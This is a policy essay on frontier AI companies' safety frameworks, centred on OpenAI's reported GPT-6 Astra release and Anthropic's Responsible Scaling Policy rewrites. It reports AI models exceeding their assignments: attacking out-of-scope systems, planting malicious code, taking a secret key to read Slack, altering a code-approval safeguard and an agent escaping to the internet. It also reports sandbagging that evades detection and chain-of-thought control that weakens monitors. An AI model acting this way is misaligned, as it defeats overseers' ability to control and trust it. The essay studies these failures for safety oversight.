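OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI suspected that the model had learned some of the answers in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one from 2024, and used that to break in.

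OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra's success rate was 31.5%, compared with 5.5% for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released later in September. Astra also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in its attacks.

Next, OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in. They supervised for safety but weren't allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack, but the experts found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra adapted its attack to the public version in another 12 hours. In a separate test, it started from an ordinary user's account on a hardened operating system and took full control within 12 hours.

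Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous best model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

The exploit condition for Critical requires success against "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI's experts had shown it against only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI could have used Irregular's results to justify classifying Astra as High. It classified Astra as Critical instead, which made the model harder to release.

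### What OpenAI added before release

OpenAI had to guard against both misuse by people and Astra acting on its own. To limit misuse, it trained the model to refuse more reliably. On a set of prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals alone would be weak protection, because if an attacker tried ten such prompts, each with an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would work about 59% of the time.

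OpenAI therefore added more safeguards. Classifiers, smaller models that sort content, check Astra's internal activity and answers for signs of dangerous help. Accounts that look risky get a version of Astra that refuses more requests. Vetted security teams can apply for fuller access through a programme called Daybreak Blue, under which Astra writes a demonstration attack in 92% of tasks, up from 2.4%. Four private testing companies found no trick for bypassing the safeguards that was serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own testers, who could read Astra's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, found new tricks, and the company added protections against them.

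OpenAI used a second system to read Astra's reasoning and actions as it worked, to catch the model misbehaving on its own initiative. OpenAI estimated the overhead for its research at 20%, or about one extra chip for every five running a model. It extended the monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools, but described the overhead there only as significant.

The monitor works alongside the model instead of approving each step in advance, so an agent can do damage before the monitor intervenes. It also can't automatically pause some requests made through OpenAI's API.

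Inside the company, OpenAI encrypted Astra's files and isolated the systems that ran it. Each new version had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and then went through a period of restricted use.

### Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor

Much of this monitoring depends on the chain of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it answers or acts. OpenAI found that Astra's notes revealed less about misbehaviour than those of earlier models, and that Astra was much better at controlling what it wrote in them. Researchers gave models problems along with instructions about how to write their notes, such as alternating capital and small letters. When the notes were about a thousand tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 1.7%. When Astra was told to think about anything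 except a trivia question, its notes described sunlight on a wooden desk, and it then answered the question correctly.

In another test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy server and mentioned that a monitor was reading its notes, but didn't ask it to hide anything. Astra wrote much less than usual, and in some successful attacks it wrote no notes. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every attack.

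Misbehaviour is harder to detect from a model's actions when it involves doing a task badly. When researchers asked Astra to sandbag (deliberately underperform) on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor built to spot sandbagging caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that sandbagged in secret. This also weakens capability tests, because a low score is reassuring only if the model was trying.

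OpenAI released Astra anyway, because its tests showed that the model respected restrictions better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the hacking test behind the Hugging Face intrusion, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked decoy systems outside its assignment 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. In a simulation of 54,218 tasks from OpenAI staff, the monitor flagged 34 serious cases of misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

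The second result is weaker than it looks because the monitor judged misbehaviour partly from the chain of thought, which had become less informative. Some of the fall may therefore reflect less revealing reasoning rather than better behaviour. To check whether Astra behaved well only when it suspected a test, OpenAI removed the cases in which either model had expressed that suspicion, and the fall was still about 57%. But that check also relies on what the models wrote. The decoy result is more reliable because it counts actual attacks, although it covers only two planted systems.

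OpenAI says it will not accept a further loss of monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model is aligned. It hasn't published the limit.

### Who checked the decision?

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advised that the safeguards were sufficient, and the company's leadership made the final decision. Both relied on an internal safeguards report. OpenAI published a summary of the report and kept the rest private, partly because the details could help attackers.

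Outside testers at the UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on hard simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went outside its assignment and took malicious actions, such as slipping harmful code into a simulated open-source project or inventing identities to deceive the project's developers. When the instructions explicitly ruled out using the internet, Astra took such actions in 2 of 500 runs. It often suspected that the environment was fake, and the institute couldn't tell how much this affected its behaviour.

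Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test Astra. In 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's output mentioned that it was being evaluated. Apollo therefore thought the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. The UK institute didn't finish its tests of whether Astra could evade monitors while working as an agent.

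These testers could assess Astra's capabilities fairly well, but its behavioral tendencies less well. The published results include no outside assessment of whether the safeguards as a whole were sufficient, or of the security of OpenAI's research systems. The US government also has a voluntary review process, but its details are not public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

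Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that finding no failures in its tests did not show that Astra was reliable. The addition was honest, but it came after customers already had the model.

### Did the framework work?

There is a good case that OpenAI's framework made the company more cautious. It led OpenAI to announce a danger before it was sure of it, restrict its own research and spend heavily on monitoring. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had never before paused development over safety concerns. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, called the pause a positive sign. The restrictions slowed OpenAI's work while rivals were close behind, and models of AI races suggest that a company in that position will be tempted to cut precautions.

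The other reading is that OpenAI cleared its own product. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced the restrictions, it made clear that it would eventually release the model. The people who judged the safeguards worked for a company preparing to sell shares to the public. Even the pause may have served OpenAI's commercial interests. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought the company was making a legitimate effort but argued that more of its researchers would have left without a pause.

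On 20 September, 17 days after the release, an agent in training got past research controls that OpenAI had been confident in. The agent wasn't supposed to have internet access, but it found that it could reach a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, the service that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for the most severe alerts was meant to prevent this kind of delay.

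The breach was much less harmful than the July intrusion, and OpenAI noticed it far sooner. The company disclosed it on 25 September and paused training of its most advanced models for the second time. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, points out that this was the first escape OpenAI had reported since its August improvements, and that it suggested the improvements were insufficient. According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, training and internal use resumed on 23 October, after four weeks. OpenAI continued its product work during the pause, and on 29 September it added information to the system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra.

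OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August on the grounds that its new security requirements were in place, and 23 days later an agent found a gap in them. The escape doesn't show that releasing Astra was a mistake, because the public version has separate safeguards. OpenAI was strict in deciding whether Astra had crossed the threshold, even though this was somewhat against its own interests. It has given much less reason to trust its judgement of when safeguards are good enough, which is also harder for outsiders to check.

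### What Anthropic did

Anthropic had faced a similar decision in May 2025, when it was about to release Claude Opus 4. Its policy grouped protections into AI Safety Levels, and the third level, ASL-3, was for models that could substantially help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one trial, people using Opus 4 wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about two and a half times as high as plans by people who had only the internet.

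In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic explained that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the capability threshold that requires these protections, but could no longer rule it out, so it applied them as a precaution. They included classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights.

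Anthropic released Opus 4 the same day and announced no delay. It had been building the protections before it needed them, whereas OpenAI was still tightening its research security when it received Astra's test results. A long delay is therefore a poor measure of caution, because it may show either that a company is willing to wait or that it failed to prepare.

Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 cost it more. The model was so good at finding security flaws that Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software first. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which has no threshold for cyberattacks, did not require this. The decision shows that a company's judgement can be stricter than its written rules. However, because the policy did not cover the restriction, Anthropic had no published rule on when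 to end it. The net commercial cost is hard to estimate, because withholding a model as too dangerous also attracts a lot of attention from future customers.

At the start of September, Anthropic revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, one of which involved the UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5. In mid-August, it had argued in a 186-page report that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards set out there. If the pause began soon after the incidents, it was already under way when Anthropic published that argument. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April and had cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters.

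Both companies paused training after incidents, not because a test score had reached a capability threshold. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". A threshold is supposed to provide that predictability by triggering action before anything goes wrong.

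In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's higher threshold for biology, which concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that tests for such thresholds would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

OpenAI's tests of Astra for a similar threshold lend some support to this doubt. Evaluators can't safely have a model design a new pathogen and then build it, so they use harmless substitutes. In one test, Astra had to predict how small changes to a human protein would affect its function. OpenAI set the warning level at 0.60 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI acknowledged that such levels are hard to set. A model might improve slowly on each substitute but suddenly get much better at combining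 the skills, and a model that could deliberately underperform without being detected might show no improvement at all.

### Late reports from Google and xAI

Outsiders can examine the Astra decision because OpenAI published its evidence on the day of release. Other developers have been slower. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a short first model card about three weeks later. Its fuller documentation showed that the model had reached Google's alert threshold for cyberattacks, though not the capability threshold itself. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its work on safeguards. Its framework was meant to produce this response, but people were using the model before they could learn about the alert.

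xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with no safety report. Samuel Marks of Anthropic publicly called this reckless. The model card appeared on 20 August, six weeks later, and showed that Grok 4 had beaten human experts on several tests of biological knowledge relevant to weapons. xAI may have weighed this carefully before the release. For those six weeks, nobody outside could tell whether it had made a threshold determination at all.

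A company can publish a report and still make the wrong decision, and a rival could reasonably complain that OpenAI gets more criticism because it discloses more. But when a company doesn't publish a report, outsiders can't tell whether it was careful, which helps careless companies.

### Harm before any release decision

All these reports concern models that companies had decided to release. No release decision could have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was running an internal research model in what it called routine testing.

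OpenAI stressed that Astra was not involved. But Axios reports that another internal model from the same family found leftover signing keys in a separate July test and used them to create an administrator credential. OpenAI also paused internal deployment of a model built for long tasks after incidents in which such a model worked around its controls.

Internal deployment can be riskier than release in some respects. A developer's staff use the newest models first, often before safety tests are complete. These models may run on systems that hold the company's source code, passwords and other models' files. Alan Chan of GovAI, an AI policy think tank, told reporters in September that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) notes that Anthropic, like OpenAI, has acknowledged running models without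 their usual protections during tests that went wrong.

In the simulation of staff tasks, Astra's 34 serious flags amounted to about 0.06% of tasks. At that rate, a million tasks would produce about 630. When a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another case, it changed a safeguard that allowed only approved code to go live. An employee who did either might get a warning, but a model does the same thing in many copies at once, and a more capable one could do it less visibly.

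Outside testing before release carries similar risks. In July, Irregular told OpenAI that a misconfigured test had given OpenAI's models access to the internet. The test's fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into the real site. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), Meta's incident was also caused by a configuration error, made by an independent company testing a model still in development.

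A model's abilities develop during training, when agents may already be running code thousands of times a day, so a threshold determination made just before release comes too late for some of the danger. OpenAI's practice has moved toward earlier checks. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to document why a frontier reinforcement learning run is safe before continuing it. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treated research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages. Checks at the earlier stages will be harder for outsiders to verify, because there is no launch date, and no customers who might notice a problem.

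### Decisions, delays and costs

In each of these cases, the developer itself made the decision. No company has published the full cost of a delay. Outside experts told Fortune that the computing power for OpenAI's investigation of the July intrusion probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, not counting lost research time.

| Case | Who decided | Evidence | Delay | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
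| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Google | Cyber alert threshold reached, capability threshold not reached | None announced | Extra testing and faster work on safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic | Could not rule out substantial help with weapons | None announced | Classifiers and over 100 security controls |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | xAI | Not published until six weeks after release | None announced | Not published |
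| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic | Exceptional skill at finding security flaws | No general release at launch | Lost sales, amount unknown |
| OpenAI's first training pause, July 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face intrusion | Two weeks; largest run held until 28 August | "Great cost and delays" to research |
| Anthropic's training pause, summer 2026 | Anthropic | Two incidents during tests | Several weeks | Lost training time, amount unknown |
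| GPT-6 Astra, August–September 2026 | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group | Attacks on a hardened browser and operating system | 27 days from first notice to release | Monitoring at about 20% of the computing power monitored |
| OpenAI's second training pause, September 2026 | OpenAI | Agent reached the internet on 20 September | Four weeks | Training and internal use of its most advanced models stopped |
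| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Anthropic | Judged below the higher biology threshold | None announced | Not published |

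## Do safety commitments hold when keeping them becomes costly?

Anthropic paused some of its training in the summer of 2026, though no written rule required it to. In 2023 it had promised to stop scaling up its models if its safeguards fell behind, but it replaced that promise in February 2026 without ever having announced a pause under it. The dispute that followed is the best evidence so far of how far a company's commitments can be relied on once they become hard to keep.

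### From the 2023 promise to version 2.2

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dates from September 2023. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the company wrote that it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the safety procedures for the relevant AI Safety Level. The policy allowed an exception for rivals' behaviour only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe.

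Version 2.0, released in October 2024, kept the promise but loosened some of the rules around it. Anthropic doubled the interval between full rounds of testing to six months and stopped specifying its tests in advance. It also widened the exception, so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. In a history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it broke the literal terms of the first version in a few places. For example, one round of tests finished three days late, and some tests didn't use basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

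In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes. It also dropped a commitment to have tests for each safety level ready by the time it developed models at the level below. On 14 May it narrowed the security standard for the third level, ASL-3, so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders trying to steal a model. Eight days later it applied ASL-3 for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by describing the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophe without adequate safeguards.

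### What triggers a delay now?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic committed to keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. It now recommends that the industry adopt security strong enough to stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model, but says it can't commit to doing so alone.

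Appendix A of the policy covers competitors, and it contains the only explicit promises to delay:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.
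- **Competitors are careful.** If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

"Highly capable" refers to the threshold for automated AI research. In version 3.0, a model reached that threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. A model that crossed only the threshold for novel biological weapons would not trigger either promise to delay.

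Anthropic wouldn't have to delay a highly capable model if it had one careless rival close behind, which is when race models suggest a leader is under the most pressure to cut precautions. The burden of proof has also shifted, so uncertainty now favours continuing rather than caution. With Opus 4, Anthropic applied stronger protections because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed a threshold. Under Appendix A, it has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies.

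### Risk Reports and later revisions

Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with more disclosure. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. In each report, it must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. It must also acknowledge when a model poses significant risk, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals that it grades itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments.

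External review is mandatory only in narrow circumstances, but the terms are fairly strict. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, they see a nearly unredacted report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. But Anthropic's leaders can approve a report before the reviewers finish. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary, Williams and Freund welcomed the reports, especially their coverage of internal models, but complained that Anthropic would still be "grading its own homework".

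Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records four further revisions:

- **3.1 (2 April)** made explicit that Anthropic may pause in circumstances that Appendix A doesn't cover. Its summer pause appears to have been of this voluntary kind.
- **3.2 (29 April)** let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review, and required its approval of the reviewers.
- **3.3 (26 May)** redefined the threshold for novel weapons. A model now has to replace the expertise of one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, where before it had to give significant help. But the weapon need only threaten harm comparable to COVID-19, instead of far worse.
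- **3.4 (8 July)** required Anthropic to disclose when it redacts a public report. It also cut the guaranteed readership of the fully unredacted version from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

Version 3.4 also clarified the threshold for automated research. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably involve automation. Doubling is a high bar. If a year's progress normally equals the gain from a ninefold increase in computing power, it would have to equal the gain from an 81-fold increase. The threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress constant.

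### Does a lone pause help careless developers?

Anthropic's main argument for the rewrite is that if one developer pauses alone, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the newest models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said it wouldn't "actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears had not yet arisen.

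Mowshowitz replies that the old policy already dealt with this problem, because it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a less careful company got there first. The new policy lets Anthropic cross a threshold first, when the risk it adds may not be small. This objection is strong, and Appendix A answers it only when Anthropic has a clear lead, which a company that is first by a few weeks may not have.

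Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal that the danger was serious, and might have prompted others to act. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, doubts this in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expects a long period in which a company can neither show that its model is safe nor convince outsiders that it is dangerous. A pause then might look like a false alarm. He accepts that pausing to warn others could one day be Anthropic's best option, but doesn't want to promise it.

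The pauses of 2026 show that a leading company can stop some of its training for several weeks and stay in business. They are weak evidence about the pause that worried Karnofsky, which might have lasted years. OpenAI also paused some of its training that summer, so Anthropic wasn't clearly acting alone.

If competition is the problem, Anthropic has a strong reason to seek rules that bind everyone. Williams and Freund think it has lobbied for such rules less than its own argument implies it should. I.M.J. McInnis, a commenter quoted by Mowshowitz, goes further and argues that by disparaging the idea of a pause, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, helped create the political climate the company now cites. Anthropic does say that governments or other outside bodies should judge every developer's safety arguments. But Karnofsky largely treats weak political will as a given, although a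 company as prominent as Anthropic has some power to change it.

### Were the thresholds too ambiguous?

Anthropic had hoped that seeing a model cross a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

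Something similar happened with AI research. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached its threshold of fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed that threshold in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and kept only a higher one. It also removed the accompanying requirement to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models, although it had already begun publishing reports on the subject voluntarily.

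Uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold doesn't by itself justify dropping a promise to pause, because a company can treat doubtful cases as crossings, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. Karnofsky's better argument is that if a finding could stop the company's work for years, the people assessing the model will be under pressure to find that it hasn't crossed. He writes that Anthropic's risk assessment did feel subject to "distortive pressures".

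That is a frank admission that the consequences of finding a model dangerous can influence whether a developer reaches that finding. One remedy is to make those consequences less burdensome. Another would be to give the decision to people who don't bear them, but version 3.0 left it with the chief executive and the executive in charge of the policy. Chris Painter of METR worried that without a clear threshold, danger could rise slowly without ever setting off an alarm.

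### Are some safeguards beyond any single company?

The old policy implied that Anthropic would eventually have to protect its models from the most capable state-backed hackers. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that the highest level of this protection was "currently not possible" and that achieving it would probably require help from national security agencies. Karnofsky adds that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without a pause or something equally drastic.

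This argument depends on the one about pausing alone. If a safeguard is both necessary and impossible, the natural conclusion is that nobody should build the model yet. The impossibility is a reason for Anthropic to continue only if stopping alone would make things worse.

It also doesn't explain why Anthropic made so few unconditional promises about things it could control. Williams and Freund suggest minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, and board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability, both of which would have placed little burden on the company.

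Karnofsky's account suggests that strict requirements can work. He believes the old policy led Anthropic to make its models much harder to trick into helping with weapons than they would otherwise have been. The work needed cooperation from busy teams across the company, and the policy gave them a shared requirement. But the requirements for the next safety level were so daunting that urgency disappeared. He hopes public goals will restore it, because missing one would be embarrassing. Mowshowitz expects goals to create much less pressure than requirements. By April Anthropic had met two of the goals, but neither was a hard test, since one was to launch some security research projects and the other was to write an internal report.

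### Is a revisable promise a commitment?

Critics were angriest about what Anthropic had led people to believe. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment, like Odysseus having himself tied to the mast. One commenter discussing *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* said people had made career decisions based on the promise to pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior employee at Anthropic, had once told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". He now replied that he had been saying the conditions were clear, not that they would never change.

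Karnofsky argues that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, and says that causing a voluntary pause was never one of his main aims for such policies. He wanted them to speed up work on safeguards and give lawmakers something to copy. An early defence of such policies, *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, argued that they would make a pause more likely if safeguards weren't ready, but that they couldn't replace regulation. Karnofsky has a personal stake because he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in the company through her, as he disclosed in an earlier essay, *We're Not Ready*. But some of Anthropic's harshest critics share his conclusion. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wanted the company held to account for breaking its word. Drake Thomas, an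 Anthropic employee who supported the rewrite, conceded that the company and its staff had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were.

The promise was useful for organising work inside Anthropic, even though the company could revise it, but it failed as an assurance to outsiders. It was meant for the moment when stopping would be expensive, and Anthropic withdrew it when that moment seemed to be approaching. Rivals have little reason to slow down for a competitor that might drop its promise in the next revision.

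Williams and Freund thought Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception for competitors, or drop it openly. They preferred the last, which was more honest than quietly breaking the promise just before a launch. Mowshowitz agreed that early candour was better, but he no longer wants Anthropic to use the word "commitment" for what he considers statements of intent. He promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. The summer pause partly tests his view. Anthropic lost several weeks of training, but the pause followed embarrassing incidents and was far shorter than the old policy might have required.

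### Clauses that let a company follow its rivals

A model's marginal risk depends on the baseline, which might be a world where people have only search engines. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), examines policies that use competitors' models as the baseline. In October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with frontier safety frameworks had such policies. The researchers call this unusual, and point out that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

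OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had no clause letting it lower its safeguards in response to a less careful rival. The April 2025 version lets it lower them part of the way towards the rival's, but only if it can "rigorously confirm" that the rival's model is at the High or Critical capability level without comparable safeguards, and judges that overall risk won't meaningfully rise.

Each of these judgements is difficult. A company can't be sure how capable a rival's model is; Anthropic couldn't even settle whether its own Opus 4 had crossed a threshold. Nor can it see all of the rival's safeguards. A second poorly protected model also adds to the risk of misuse unless attackers already know about the first, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. Accidents are even harder to excuse by pointing to a rival. If a model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, the harm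 grows with the number of people using it, whatever competitors do.

Even companies that judged all this perfectly could raise the total risk a long way. Suppose companies A, B and C each have a model with a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and that the three chances are independent. Each company will replace its model only if the new one is no more than half a percentage point riskier than the riskiest rival model. They take turns:

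| Release | Risk of the new model | Total risk from all three |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.0% each | 3.0% |
| A | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| B | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| C | 2.5% | 5.9% |
| A | 3.0% | 7.3% |
| B | 3.5% | 8.7% |
| C | 4.0% | 10.1% |

Every release complies with the rule, yet the total risk more than triples. A's second release doubles its own risk from 1.5% to 3%, but compared with C's 2.5%, the increase appears to be only half a percentage point. Even if the models' risks didn't add up because every attacker used the most dangerous model available, the total would still rise from 1% to 4%. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" problem.

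OpenAI's clause would prevent this sequence, because a company that stays more protective than its rival can't become the riskier of the two. But one careless rival could still lead the others to weaken their safeguards. If C jumped straight to 4% while A and B stayed at 1%, the total risk would be 5.9%. If A and B then relaxed their safeguards until they were just below 4%, it would be about 11%. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule that out, but the company hasn't defined a "meaningful" increase. Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must now approve any decision that relies heavily on the same reasoning, which provides a partial check.

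### Did other developers move the same way?

Google DeepMind made its commitments conditional a year before Anthropic's rewrite, and then partly reversed the change. In February 2025 it wrote that it might not adopt its own safety protocols unless other organisations adopted similar ones. It deleted that line in September 2025, but said it might still lower security for a model if public models with weaker protection were at least as capable.

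Meta's first framework, also from February 2025, makes the comparison with competitors part of the threshold. A model is critical only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies released equally dangerous models, neither would be critical, because the catastrophe could happen with the other. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test. Their brief counts xAI among the organisations with a framework but doesn't list it among those that compare themselves with competitors, so it provides no evidence that xAI moved in the same direction.

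OpenAI may be moving towards stricter rules. In May 2026 it called its Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was rewriting the document, after the Hugging Face intrusion and the first signs that its Astra model might be Critical (Constantin, 2026). On 28 September OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify new training practices. The guidelines it published that day cover technical safeguards, operating procedures and investigations of misaligned behaviour. They would require safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, which the April 2025 Preparedness Framework doesn't. How much the revision constrains OpenAI will also depend on whether it keeps the competitor clause and the duty to halt development of a Critical model.

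### New knowledge or rising cost?

Companies should revise their policies as they learn. Karnofsky is right that a rule written in 2023 for chatbots might be a bad rule for agents, and that staff who have to follow a bad rule tend to comply literally without serving its purpose. But a company that finds a rule expensive will also be quick to find fault with it. Outsiders can check several things to judge why a company changed a rule, though they can't know executives' motives directly.

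One sign that a developer changed a commitment because of what it learned is that the change matches the lesson. Anthropic learned that its thresholds were hard to measure, which is a good reason to redefine them or test differently, but a weaker reason to stop promising to pause. The rest of its case for dropping that promise is about the downsides of pausing when competitors don't. Karnofsky writes that the rewrite wasn't prompted by a recent discovery that regulation was unlikely. Anthropic therefore seems to have redefined the research threshold mainly because of what it learned, and to have dropped the promise mainly because of the downsides of keeping it, whether or not that was the right decision.

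The timing of a policy change can also raise suspicion about the reason for it. Anthropic excluded insiders from the threats covered by its ASL-3 standard eight days before it first had to meet that standard. It said it expected misuse to come from large numbers of users tricking the model, not from a few employees stealing it. But Karnofsky thinks some staff had been aiming for protection against insiders, and he calls that goal unrealistic in the time available. The February 2026 rewrite also came just as it was becoming hard to rule out that a model had crossed one of the old thresholds. However, Thomas says staff had wide access to early discussion of a similar policy from January 2025, which makes the timing of the rewrite less suspicious.

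If a company revises its rules only because of what it learns, it should sometimes find that they were too lax. Anthropic has tightened some of its rules. It added a weapons threshold in 2025 and strengthened external review in 2026. But both of its major rewrites, in 2024 and 2026, gave it more freedom to proceed when competitors are careless. Version 3.0 would look more like learning if Anthropic had paired it with an equally demanding constraint that didn't depend on anyone else.

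Companies could make these judgements easier. Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the company can publish a new version on the day it takes effect. A notice period would give outsiders time to object. Applying weaker terms only to models whose training hasn't begun would stop a company from rewriting a threshold for a model that is about to reach it. According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky has privately written down the conditions in which he would favour a unilateral pause. If Anthropic published such a list, outsiders could compare it with what the company did when those conditions arose.

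## Can employees stop or slow an unsafe project?

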